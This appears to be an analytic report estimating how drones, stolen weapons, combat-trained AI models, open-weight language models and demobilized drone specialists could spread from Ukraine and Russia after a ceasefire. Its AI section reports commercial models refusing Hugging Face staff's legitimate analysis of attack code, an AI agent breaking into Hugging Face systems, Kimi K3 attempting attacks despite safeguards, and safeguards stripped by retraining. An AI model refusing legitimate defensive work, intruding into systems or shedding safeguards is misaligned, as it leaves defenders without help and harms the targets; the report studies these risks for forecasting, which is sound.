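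Headlines went further within hours. Secolo d'Italia's *Mafia, l'Sos di de Lucia in audizione* (2026) reported that the mafia was already arming itself with such drones. *Прокурор Палермо* (2026), in the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели, reported that it was buying up combat drones and ammunition in Ukraine. In September the French site Atlantico ran an opinion column, Auclert's *Comment la corruption en Ukraine alimente le trafic de drones vers l'Europe* (2026). It claimed that the Ukrainian drone had replaced the Kalashnikov as the European mafia's favourite weapon, although the Palermo gang had Kalashnikovs and no drone.

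The largest figure in the coverage is 780,465 weapons lost or stolen since 2022, including 149,000 in the first five months of 2026. Caridi and Pipitone took it from Ukrainian interior ministry data on the website Opendatabot. Some of the weapons were certainly stolen, and Ukrainian security services arrested serving and former soldiers in at least three operations between March and May. But the total is only a count of weapons that are unaccounted for. One soldier told Schroeder and colleagues that the army won't accept that a rifle was destroyed unless someone brings back a piece of it. Many of the missing weapons are probably buried on the battlefield or in Russian hands.

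The figure does allow a rough check on the base rate. If Ukraine's armed forces still have about 7 million firearms, as they did two decades ago, they have lost 11 percent of them in just under four and a half years. That is 2.5 percent a year, which is within the range from past wars. The rate rose to about 5 percent a year in early 2026, but the increase isn't a strong reason to raise the estimate, because heavier fighting or a backlog of paperwork could explain it and combat losses would stop at a ceasefire.

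The retellings described missing weapons as smuggled. The Italian headline said that thieves had taken 800,000 pieces "from our aid", although the ministry's total doesn't show that the weapons were donated. On the same day, Life.ru's *Il Fatto Quotidiano* (2026) reported that the weapons had ended up on Europe's black market. The Belarusian state outlet SB News, in *About 800,000 firearms and ammunition gone missing in Ukraine*, credited de Lucia with saying that many of them reach Europe, a claim that does not appear in the fuller accounts of his testimony.

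In November, the Russian state broadcaster RT attributed the 800,000 figure to EU audits in *«Помогают наркокартелям воевать с властями»* (2026). It linked to the Italian article, which attributes the figure to the Ukrainian ministry. RT added its own claim that Ukrainian elites may have moved hundreds of thousands of weapons worth $1.9 billion to the black market. The $1.9 billion comes from US audits and is the value of donated weapons that were unaccounted for, not of weapons known to have been sold. Later in the article, RT says the $1.9 billion may include tens of thousands of weapons, not hundreds of thousands.

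A claim by Spanish police about ammunition deserves more attention. They think that NATO-calibre cartridges held by drug traffickers very probably come from Ukraine, according to a June 2026 programme on the German broadcaster ARD that Caridi and Pipitone cite. In February 2025, a European police official told the Small Arms Survey that Spain could not link any case to Ukraine. The police may have found evidence of a link since then. But many countries make these cartridges, so only lot numbers would show whether the traffickers' came from Ukraine.

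| Claim | First source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Sicilian mafia wants armed drones | Prosecutor's testimony and one interrupted purchase | Good for the interest, poor for a link to Ukraine |
| Drones have replaced Kalashnikovs among European criminals | Opinion column | Very poor |
| 780,465 weapons are lost or stolen | Ukrainian interior ministry | Fair as a count of missing weapons, poor as a measure of trafficking |
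| About 800,000 weapons reached Europe's black market | Retellings of the ministry figure | Unsupported |
| Ukrainian elites sold $1.9 billion of weapons | RT's reading of US audits | Unsupported |
| Spanish traffickers have cartridges from Ukraine | Spanish police, through ARD | Plausible, but needs lot numbers |

### Why so little has turned up abroad

The Global Initiative has followed arms flows from Ukraine since 2023 and has recorded no confirmed trafficking, according to Caridi and Pipitone. An INTERPOL official told the Small Arms Survey in February 2025 that police had made some seizures at borders, but "nothing significant". The weapons belonged to a few refugees, who were each carrying one for themselves.

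One explanation is that Ukraine's controls work. Its courts punish even small lapses. A dentist in Mykolaiv let a unit store weapons in his garage and got a year's probation for not having them removed after the unit stopped needing them. Soldiers have faced charges or fines for failing to document how they used Javelins. In surveys, household gun ownership has also stayed at about its pre-invasion level, although some owners of illegal guns will not admit to having them.

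The other explanation is that sellers are waiting for the border to open. During the war, soldiers need their weapons, and checkpoints make it risky to carry any away from the front. Interviews with 48 current and former Ukrainian fighters suggest there is plenty to sell later. Some units keep captured weapons off the books, partly because registering one takes at least 34 steps. "You won't go to prison for losing a trophy weapon," one soldier said. After a ceasefire, these soldiers will have little use for them, and no record will show that any are missing. Poland's police chief, Marek Boroń, is preparing for more illegal arms trading once the war ends, according to Попов.

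Under both explanations, we would expect few seizures abroad while the fighting lasts, so the low number doesn't show which is right. Growing hoards far from the front, with many weapons of the same model, would suggest that dealers are waiting. Police have found some large private collections, but most seizures are small, which suggests that organised hoarding isn't yet common. Both explanations could also be right, with good control over registered weapons and very little over the rest.

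FPV drones don't last long in storage, so dealers can't wait as long to sell them as they can with rifles. The lack of confirmed drone smuggling is still only mildly reassuring, because drones became this plentiful only recently and are hard to recognise as weapons at a border. The evidence so far supports keeping the 1 to 3 percent estimate for drones in guarded stores and using a rate several times higher for those that front-line units hold without records.

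## Estimating the spread of software, battlefield data and open-weight models

A loss rate of 1 to 3 percent a year makes sense for drones, because a thief who steals one crate doesn't get the others. But a single stolen copy of a guidance program can supply any number of users, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that at least one copy gets out and who is likely to receive it.

### One copy is enough

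Suppose 1,000 depots hold 600 FPV drones each, and thieves have a 0.1 percent chance of emptying any given depot in a year. On average they will take 600 drones a year, or 0.1 percent of the total. Now suppose 1,000 companies and military units each hold a copy of the same guidance program, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of losing it. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that all of them keep their copies safe for a year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one escape is the remainder:

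1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over three years it rises to 95 percent.

Better security also does less to protect software than hardware. If every depot halves its risk, thieves take half as many drones, but if every holder of the program does the same, the yearly chance of an escape only falls from 63 to 39 percent. To bring it down to 5 percent, each of the 1,000 holders would need a risk of about 1 in 20,000, or the owner would have to cut the number of holders to about 50 at the original risk.

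Real holders are not independent, because they may use the same server, hire the same contractors or depend on the same government. If a single shared weakness caused every loss, all 1,000 copies would be lost together or not at all, and the yearly chance of at least one loss would be just 0.1 percent. If losses never coincided, exactly one holder would lose its copy every year, and the chance would be 100 percent. A risk of 0.1 percent per holder is therefore consistent with any overall chance between those two figures.

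The most important shared cause is state collapse. Suppose each holder's risk is 0.05 percent in a normal year and 1 percent in a collapse year, and one year in 20 is a collapse year. The average risk is still about 0.1 percent, but the chance of an escape is 39 percent in a normal year and almost 100 percent in a collapse year. A separate estimate for each way the war could end is better than a single estimate based on the average risk.

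An escaped file may also not spread far. An intelligence service that steals a guidance program will probably keep it to itself. If only one escape in ten reaches somebody who passes the file on freely, the yearly chance that it becomes widely available is about 10 percent instead of 63 percent.

### What a ceasefire would change

Four kinds of software and data could spread after the war, and the war's end affects access to only two of them.

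| What could spread | Who can get it now | What the end of the war changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public autopilot code and general vision models | Anyone | Nothing |
| Models tuned on combat footage | Armies, approved companies and possibly whoever finds a drone carrying one | A lot, as companies fail, staff leave and surplus drones spread |
| Labelled battlefield data | Mainly the Ukrainian defence ministry, which lets partners train on it | Something, as new footage stops and old footage loses value |
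| General open-weight language models | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing |

Free programs that keep a small aircraft level and fly it between points on a map have been public for more than a decade. General vision models that find people and vehicles in pictures are also easy to get. Someone who got copies of such software from a Ukrainian engineer would gain nothing that was not already online. Improvements that companies made during the war and kept private are not already online, so a forecaster should count them with the combat models.

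### Battlefield data and the models trained on it

In March 2026 Ukraine became the first country to let foreign partners train AI models on real battlefield data, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The main platform for this, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from the army's DELTA battle-management system. Companies need a licence, and the ministry rejects applicants that have Russian owners, do business in Russia or are under sanctions, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

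Britain joined Ukraine's programme for training AI on battlefield data in August. Germany had agreed a similar partnership in April, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Up to a dozen British companies will work inside a secure system that does not let them download the dataset. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

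*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that the ban on downloads preserves Ukraine's bargaining power, since a partner who already had the videos would need Ukraine less. The ban also limits leakage, because it keeps the number of holders close to one. In the example above, there was a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 holders would leak the data. A single platform could be 600 times as likely to lose the data as any one of those holders and still be safer than all of them together.

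Some footage may be outside this system. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence was set to train models on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. If the company keeps its own copy, it is another holder of the footage.

The download ban protects the footage but not the models that companies train on it. Drone makers need to take these models off the platform, because a drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry the model on board. Anyone who recovers such a drone may be able to copy the model, depending on how well the maker locked it. Russia has probably recovered some of these drones already.

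The number of companies training models on combat data gives a rough minimum for the risk that such a model will spread. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that more than 100 firms were doing so by June 2026 and describes a second government platform. Nobody has measured how often such firms lose files. With 100 independent firms, the chance that at least one loses a model within three years is 26 percent if each has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and 95 percent if the risk is 1 percent. The higher rate seems more realistic after a ceasefire, when many small firms will lose their only customer and their engineers will look for other work. If one in ten lost models reaches somebody who shares it freely, the chance that a combat model becomes widely available within three years is between 3 and 26 percent.

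Surplus drones raise these figures. If one in 20 of the 600,000 leftover FPV drones carries a combat model and guarded stores lose 1 percent a year, 300 drones carrying the model will leak in the first year. Unless the locks are good, at least one copy will almost certainly reach an unauthorised holder even if the Ukrainian state survives. Russian firms have models of their own, and a leak from either side would be enough to put a combat model in unauthorised hands.

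The full labelled dataset is less likely to leak, because the ministry can keep it in one place. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, which is a guess, the risk over three years is about 6 percent. This estimate would not hold if Russia won, because Russia could capture the platform or staff could leave with copies.

The value of a leaked combat model would depend on the buyer. The ministry reports that its detection system finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Such a system would help an army or a rebel group fighting one, but software trained to find artillery would be of little use to a gang that wants to kill a particular man. Terminal guidance is more useful to criminals because the pilot picks the target and the software only has to follow it.

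Battlefield data also loses value as fighting changes, and Steckler and Winter-Levy stress that much of Ukraine's advantage comes from the new data the war keeps producing. After a ceasefire, the supply of new footage would mostly stop. Kyiv might then want to sell wider access while the data still has value, and each deal would increase the number of parties holding trained models. The models are already moving into other uses. Antoniuk reports that the first product of the British partnership will help guard a defence site, and that British officials see later uses at airports and prisons.

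### How far open models trail closed ones

The general language models that anyone can download are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

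Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to five months on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

A model that is only slightly behind on average can be far behind on a particular skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July. But in a joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

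For a forecast about armed groups, the exact lag between closed and open models matters less than whether any open model can do what the groups want. Once one can, it stays available permanently. If the lag remains between two and six months, groups will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models by about June 2027. They might have to wait longer if companies stop publishing their best weights.

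Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3. Few gangs own that many, though they could rent computing power or use a smaller model. A model of this size can't run on an FPV drone, so it is more likely to help with planning, programming and translation than with steering.

### Who uses open models, and what their makers can remove

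CSIS found that Russian developers build military applications on open-weight models, which is good evidence of military use. There is less evidence about armed groups. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude that the skills people have carried out of war zones so far have not included knowledge of AI. They cite documented plots in which attackers used AI for planning, and they expect such help to make attacks more frequent and more successful. They are only moderately confident about this, and they estimate the direction of the change but not its size.

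Developers can try to limit misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply. Even without such retraining, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

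| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the rest. One company's restraint also does little unless its competitors do the same, because a hacker who wants the strongest open model can use the DeepSeek model and lose only about five points.

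Removing what a drone attacker needs would be even harder. Texts about hacking can at least be recognised, but the software that follows a moving car is much the same as the software that lets a hobby drone film a cyclist. A drone maker who removed this tracking software would ruin the product for ordinary customers.

### The dispute over withholding weights

The other option is to withhold the weights. Supporters of withholding point out that nobody can recall a published model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Supporters of release answer that dangerous groups will find a substitute anyway, so withholding mainly holds back defenders. One substitute is a distilled model, which a developer trains on the outputs of a better one. A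 US government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling a model from the American company Anthropic.

An incident in July 2026 supports the argument about defenders. An AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis on their own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

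Commey (2026) built a mathematical model of the dispute that month in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and has since revised it. The paper compares four policies by their benefits minus their harms, with later years counting for less. The developer of an AI model can keep it behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

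Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy it through distillation or use a foreign one. Opportunists do harm mainly when access is easy. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have few resources. Sophisticated attackers can strip out safeguards. The safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but they also make defenders' work 13 percent less effective.

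Commey also assumes that if a developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders need 1.43, and that the chance of finding one stays constant over time. The share of a group still without a substitute after *t* years is then *e*^(−*t*/average wait). After one year, 39 percent of the sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack one. Publishing at the start would therefore give new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also help nearly all the opportunists, who rarely find substitutes on their own.

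Commey calculated the welfare of each policy with these starting values, and then again with 2,048 other combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 7% |

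The first two policies are nearly tied, and both end in publication. A head start works only if defenders get their protection running before attackers find a substitute. With the starting values, a three-month head start gives a defender a 42 percent chance of doing so. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year head start gives an 11 percent chance.

The ranking reverses in favour of controlled access when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38 percent of those with the most. Large, irreversible losses also favour it. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, publication may give attackers more new capability than it gives defenders. Commey's results depend most on the assumed size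 of benefits such as privacy and competition, which the starting values set higher for more open policies. Controlled access was best in 31.5 percent of the combinations where openness brought the smallest benefits and in 6.5 percent of those where it brought the largest.

Commey's inputs are illustrative, not measured, so the shares in the table are not probabilities. With a wider range of inputs, controlled access was best in 32 percent of combinations, up from 18 percent. The analysis is useful for raising the question of who could get a substitute anyway, and how soon.

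The answer to that question depends on the kind of drone software. Withholding makes more sense for a targeting model tuned on combat footage, because few groups outside Ukraine and Russia could build a good substitute and a police force or a prison would gain almost no protection from having one. Software that spots incoming drones is much more useful to defenders. The Ukrainian ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a collection of images of Shaheds and other aerial targets that companies use to train such models. Ukraine could share detection software widely and still restrict its ground-targeting models. Interceptors are a harder case, because software that steers one drone into another could probably be adapted to other targets.

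It is mostly too late to limit the spread of general language models by withholding them. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's models are already public, so an American company that withholds a similar model does not keep that level of capability from anyone who can run the public ones.

### Is software the bottleneck?

Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose sharply before good guidance software spread, which suggests that software was not what held attackers back. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. Terminal guidance did not become common even in Ukraine until later. Cartel members also reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion for flight training, which suggests that they thought skill was what they lacked.

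One weakness of this evidence is that many of the attackers presumably used commercial drones, which have built-in software that keeps them steady. Software may once have been a bottleneck for simple attacks, but ordinary manufacturers removed that bottleneck years ago. It is unclear whether more advanced software would make a large difference now.

A simple formula helps to answer it:

hits = armed drones available × share of flights that hit

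Guidance software only affects the second term, the hit rate. Suppose a group has 20 armed drones and a novice pilot who hits the target one time in five. It can expect four hits. Software that raises the rate to one in two would bring this to ten, but so would having 50 armed drones with the same pilot. Software can't make up for a lack of explosives. Since shops sell the other parts, explosive charges are probably the scarcest input for most gangs, followed by skilled pilots.

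Software is more likely to be the bottleneck for groups that fight armies than for gangs. Terminal guidance in Ukraine cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, a four- to ninefold gain. Much of that gain came from defeating jammers, which a gang's victims seldom have. A rebel group fighting a modern army faces jamming as the Ukrainians did, and it may already have plenty of explosives.

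Software could also become the bottleneck for large-scale attacks. A hand-flown FPV strike takes three to six people, so an attack with 100 drones at once would need several hundred. Fully autonomous drones would need far fewer people, a reduction that pilot training could not achieve. A forecast should therefore assume that leaked guidance software would modestly increase the danger from gangs, increase it more for armed groups that already have drones and explosives, and create a small chance of attacks much bigger than any such group could carry out with its own pilots.

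## Estimating what demobilized operators and engineers will do

A ceasefire will send home many people who can fly attack drones, repair them or adapt their software, and some could sell those skills to criminals or armed groups. Nobody has measured how often drone specialists do this after a war. The nearest evidence comes from disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) programmes and studies of their participants. In Colombia, which has the best records, roughly a tenth to a quarter of former fighters returned to some kind of crime, but few of those crimes resembled teaching military skills. For every 100,000 people with drone training, a reasonable range for the number who will sell lessons is 100 to 1,000, with a middle estimate of about 300.

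### Weapons handed in per fighter

Officials often judge a DDR programme by how many weapons it collects per fighter. The table uses rounded totals from the UN and the Colombian government.

| Programme | People | Weapons | Weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 2003–04 | 103,000 | 28,000 | 0.27 |
| Sierra Leone, 1998–2002 | 72,000 | 42,000 | 0.58 |
| Colombia, paramilitaries, mid-2000s | 32,000 | 18,000 | 0.57 |
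| Colombia, FARC rebels, 2017 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 1.3 |

Liberia's ratio of weapons to participants looks very low mainly because so many participants had never fought. The programme paid each participant $300 and accepted 150 rounds of ammunition in place of a gun, so it attracted far more people than the roughly 38,000 fighters planners had expected. If only 38,000 of the participants were real fighters, they handed in about 0.75 weapons each.

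The ratio for the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, depends just as much on whom we count. About 7,000 members gathered in the camps where the UN collected weapons. Roughly 13,000 eventually demobilized, including prisoners and part-time militia members. Dividing by that larger number halves the ratio to 0.7. An analyst can't use either ratio to work out how many guns the fighters kept, because nobody knows how many they had.

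The ratio is misleading for drone crews, because a crew uses up its drones as it fights and may arrive at a demobilization centre with nothing to hand in.

Programmes also lose people between demobilization and reintegration. Sierra Leone demobilized 71,043 fighters, but only about 55,000 received help returning to civilian life. A forecaster estimating how many people a programme might influence should use the second number.

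### How many former fighters return to crime

Colombia's records are good because tens of thousands of former paramilitaries and guerrillas registered with a reintegration agency, and researchers could match those registrations with police files. Of 16,834 people who registered in 2006, 7.3 percent reoffended within two years, according to *Recidivism among ex-combatants of illegal armed groups in Colombia*, a Cambridge thesis. A decade later, *Education key to keep Colombia’s ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (Colombia Reports, 2016) reported that the agency had about 60,000 people on its register and put the overall reoffending rate at 20 percent.

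These two rates are consistent. If 7.3 percent of those who have stayed out of trouble reoffend in every two-year period, the share who have reoffended after six years is:

1 − 0.927³ ≈ 20%

Official files miss many offenders, though. In *Wartime ties and the social logic of crime* (2020), Daly, Paler and Samii combined Colombian government records with a survey designed to get honest answers about crime. They had described the data earlier on Good Authority (2016), a political science site. The survey covered 1,158 former fighters in 47 municipalities, including some in prison. The attorney general's files linked 11 percent of the former fighters to crime, less than half the 24 percent found when the researchers added the survey answers.

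Even a low rate of reoffending among individuals can hide a serious problem, because a few people can rebuild an armed group. *Peer Effects and Recidivism* (Vásquez-Cortés, 2024) reports that police arrested about 15 percent of Colombia's former paramilitaries in the years after they demobilized, yet almost half of the paramilitary factions took up arms again. The FARC did better at first, with about 95 percent of its roughly 14,000 members, including all the top commanders, demobilizing after the 2016 peace agreement. But within a few years, dozens of splinter groups had taken over about half of its former territory. Mid-level commanders with access to illegal income probably led many of these groups.

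Most people who demobilize in Ukraine and Russia will be regular soldiers, and their service may make them more likely to commit crimes too, as *Post-9/11 War Deployments Increased Crime among Veterans* (2020) found for American troops. But veterans who get into fights are a very different problem from those who train gangs, and are surely much more common.

### What reintegration programmes changed

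Early research on DDR was discouraging. Humphreys and Weinstein's survey of 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone, published in 2007, found little sign that participants in the programme did better than non-participants. Fighters from units that had abused civilians had the most trouble gaining acceptance at home. *Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups* (Morel and Lulseged, 2025) notes that the programmes also did not work well for fighters with more education or higher rank, a result that matters for engineers and officers.

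The study did not assign fighters to the programme at random, so comparing participants with non-participants may be misleading. Fighters who expected to manage alone could skip the programme, while those with the worst prospects had the most reason to join. In that case, a useful programme would appear to have had no effect.

In Burundi, an administrative failure kept some former fighters out of a World Bank programme for reasons unrelated to their own choices, which allowed a fairer comparison. Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii (2013), in *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life*, compared them with fighters who had received its benefits. The programme reduced the share living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points but did not make participants more supportive of the peace accord or the government. The study measured income and attitudes, and a veteran with a higher income might still accept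 an offer from a gang.

Blattman and Annan came closer to measuring that decision with a randomized trial in Liberia, published in 2016. The trial involved 1,123 men at high risk of returning to violence. Most were former fighters, and many were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who could join a programme of farm training, counselling, tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, participants farmed more and spent roughly a fifth less time on illicit work, but few gave it up entirely. Morel and Lulseged add that the programme had no significant effect on antisocial behaviour or attitudes to violence.

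War broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire during the study, and recruiters came looking for experienced men. Participants showed less interest in fighting there than the comparison group. Roughly a third of participants had not yet received their supplies because of a delivery problem and were expecting cash instead. These men reduced their illicit and mercenary activity the most, apparently because they stood to lose the cash if they left. The lottery did not decide who had to wait, so this evidence is weaker than the main result, but it suggests that an expected payment can discourage such activity more than one already spent.

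All three countries are poor, and their programmes mostly served men with few legal ways to earn money. Morel and Lulseged judge the evidence too limited for strong policy advice and call for tests in middle-income countries with stronger institutions. Ukraine and Russia both have at least that level of income and institutional strength, so the one-fifth effect in Liberia is only a rough guide to how much a good programme might achieve in either country.

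### Income or old comrades

Researchers disagree about how much money influences whether former fighters turn to crime. Daly and colleagues found that former paramilitaries and guerrillas in Colombia were more likely to commit crimes if they stayed close to their comrades, and especially to their commanders, who passed on criminal skills and made crime seem normal. The study found no sign that lack of work, depression or trauma led people into crime.

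Friendship with a former commander may not be the cause of the crime, because someone who already intends to commit crimes has a good reason to keep in touch with his old commander. To address this, Vásquez-Cortés studied illegal gold mining and the arrests of more than 16,000 former paramilitaries between 2013 and 2016. When illegal gold became more profitable in one area, arrests of former fighters rose there. Arrests also rose among those fighters' wartime comrades in places where gold had not become more profitable, which is hard to explain unless comrades influence one another.

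The two effects were similar in size. A one-standard-deviation rise in illegal profits was associated with about 0.38 more arrests, and a one-standard-deviation rise in comrades' arrests with about 0.48 more. Most of the crimes behind the pattern require several people. Arrests depend partly on how hard the police are looking, but that is unlikely to explain why arrests rose among comrades elsewhere.

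*Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (Kaplan and Nussio, 2018) linked reoffending to weak family ties, little education, antisocial personality traits and the presence of criminal groups nearby. According to The Society Pages (2016), a sociology site, Kaplan and Nussio matched a 2008 survey of 1,485 former fighters by the Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research centre, with police records of arrests up to June 2012. Worsening economic opportunities had little effect. Former fighters who earned a high-school diploma were 44 percent less likely to commit crimes, though people who finish school after years in the jungle may already be unusually determined.

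The Liberian and Colombian findings conflict less than they seem to. Behaviour changed when Blattman and Annan gave men the prospect of more legal income, and it changed when illegal income rose in Vásquez-Cortés's study. Daly and colleagues, like Kaplan and Nussio, mostly compared people with better and worse ordinary job prospects. The Colombian state was also offering former fighters financial help, which may have made those differences smaller. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to the unemployment rate than to whether a specialist expects a legal income that crime would put at risk, and whether he knows someone who can introduce him to a buyer.

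*Recidivism Risks in the “Differential Assistance” Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups* (Downing, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 50 people who had left Colombian armed groups, conducted as part of a project by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the UN University. Half had been invited to join an armed group since leaving, usually with an offer of money. Some invitations came from groups other than the one the person had left. Recruiters may have wanted anyone with experience, or people who knew a rival group from the inside.

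Seven of the 25 people who had received an invitation, or 28 percent, felt tempted. This figure could be too low, because people who accepted an offer would have left the programme before the interviews, and those who stayed risked losing benefits if they admitted temptation. With only 25 people, the true share could easily be 15 or 45 percent.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents said nothing would make them join a group again. Self-protection was the most common reason among the rest, at 22 percent, ahead of better pay at 16 percent. A veterans' programme that offers only jobs would not help people who might rejoin because they are afraid.

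### Why drone specialists may behave differently

Drone engineers have much better prospects for legal work than most people in these studies. About 90 percent of Colombia's former fighters left their groups without a high-school diploma. A Ukrainian who can repair radios or retrain recognition software could work for a drone maker, a farm-equipment company or a foreign army. There is a precedent in Russia, where about a tenth of the IT workforce reportedly left after the invasion, and many of those people helped the economies of Armenia and Georgia grow quickly, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Crime and Peace* (2025). The report warns that some might turn to online fraud, but it gives no count of any who did.

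These prospects are less secure than they look, because thousands of specialists might look for work at once if the army's orders collapse after a peace agreement. Educated fighters in Sierra Leone also had more trouble than others fitting back into the economy. But having such trouble does not mean turning to crime, and the Colombian result on diplomas suggests that education lowers that risk.

Scarce skills, however, make recruitment more likely. A gang has little reason to pay a foreign rifleman when it can find one at home, but it may pay a great deal for someone who can train a whole drone team. The average rates at which former fighters in Colombia returned to crime can't show how people respond to such an offer, because the usual offences there were drug trafficking, organised crime and illegal possession of weapons.

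A drone specialist can also teach from home. Someone in Lviv or Rostov could keep a legal job and review a client's flight videos in the evening. This would be harder to detect than what DDR programmes assume a fighter who returns to violence will do, which is leave home, rejoin a group or pick up a weapon. Police or neighbours may notice any of those. In Colombia, the justice system missed more than half of the offenders, even though their crimes often had victims or witnesses. Justice systems would probably miss a far larger share of people who sell advice online.

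Kempkey and colleagues argue in their paper on AI and smaller wars that the most valuable knowledge from a war zone is practical knowledge of how to use a weapon under real conditions and get around an enemy's defences. Some of that is hard to teach a beginner by video. An instructor who travels will therefore usually be more dangerous than one who teaches remotely, but border police have some chance of noticing him.

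Other wartime specialists have already started working for profit. In late 2023, a group active in dark-web drug markets took over KillNet, a Russian hacker group that had attacked government websites in NATO countries. The new owners redirected it toward profit, and its targets came to include gambling businesses. No drone unit is publicly known to have made a similar change. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime has written a hypothetical scenario, meant to help police plan, in which a gang uses drones to deliver drugs, watch rivals and kill people.

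### Veterans in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine expects to have 4 to 5 million veterans, though another official estimate is almost 9 million. Its veterans' ministry published a new policy in November 2024, and parliament wrote the policy's goals into law in March 2025. Private employers have been quicker than the state to accommodate veterans. Even so, only 13 percent of veterans in an August 2024 survey reported no obstacles to finding a job. Many of them presumably had injuries or lacked technical skills, so drone specialists should find work more easily.

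The Ukrainian plan's scale is a weakness for this purpose. If there are 100,000 drone specialists, they make up about 2 percent of the 4 to 5 million veterans. A programme could succeed with almost all veterans and still do nothing about the few hundred people foreign buyers most want. But Ukraine will probably demobilize only part of its army, which would keep many of the best pilots on a military salary while their skills are most current.

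Less is known about Russia. It has recruited tens of thousands of soldiers with serious criminal records, and many have committed violent crimes after returning. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is a worrying precedent because some of its veterans joined gangs as hitmen or enforcers. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime judged in April 2025 that Russia's planning for its veterans was less advanced than Ukraine's and had no foreign funding or technical help.

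Most convict recruits served as assault infantry, so few of them are likely to be skilled pilots, but they are dangerous because they know people who are. A former prisoner with friends in both a drone unit and a criminal gang is well placed to introduce the two, and the Colombian studies suggest that such introductions matter more than unemployment.

Russia also has a large legal market for drone skills. The state wants nearly a million specialists by 2030, and private schools need instructors. This should keep many veterans in legal work as long as funding continues. A cut in state spending after the war would affect both veterans and schools, and outsiders would probably learn of the effects late.

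Foreign volunteers are a separate problem for both countries. They will take their training and new contacts home or to another war, where Ukrainian or Russian veterans' programmes will not cover them.

### Cartel-linked recruits in the International Legion

The best-known story about drone skills leaving Ukraine is a July 2025 Defense News report that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating people linked to Latin American drug cartels. They had allegedly joined the International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to get training with FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite the report, which drew on the specialist newsletter Intelligence Online.

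| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
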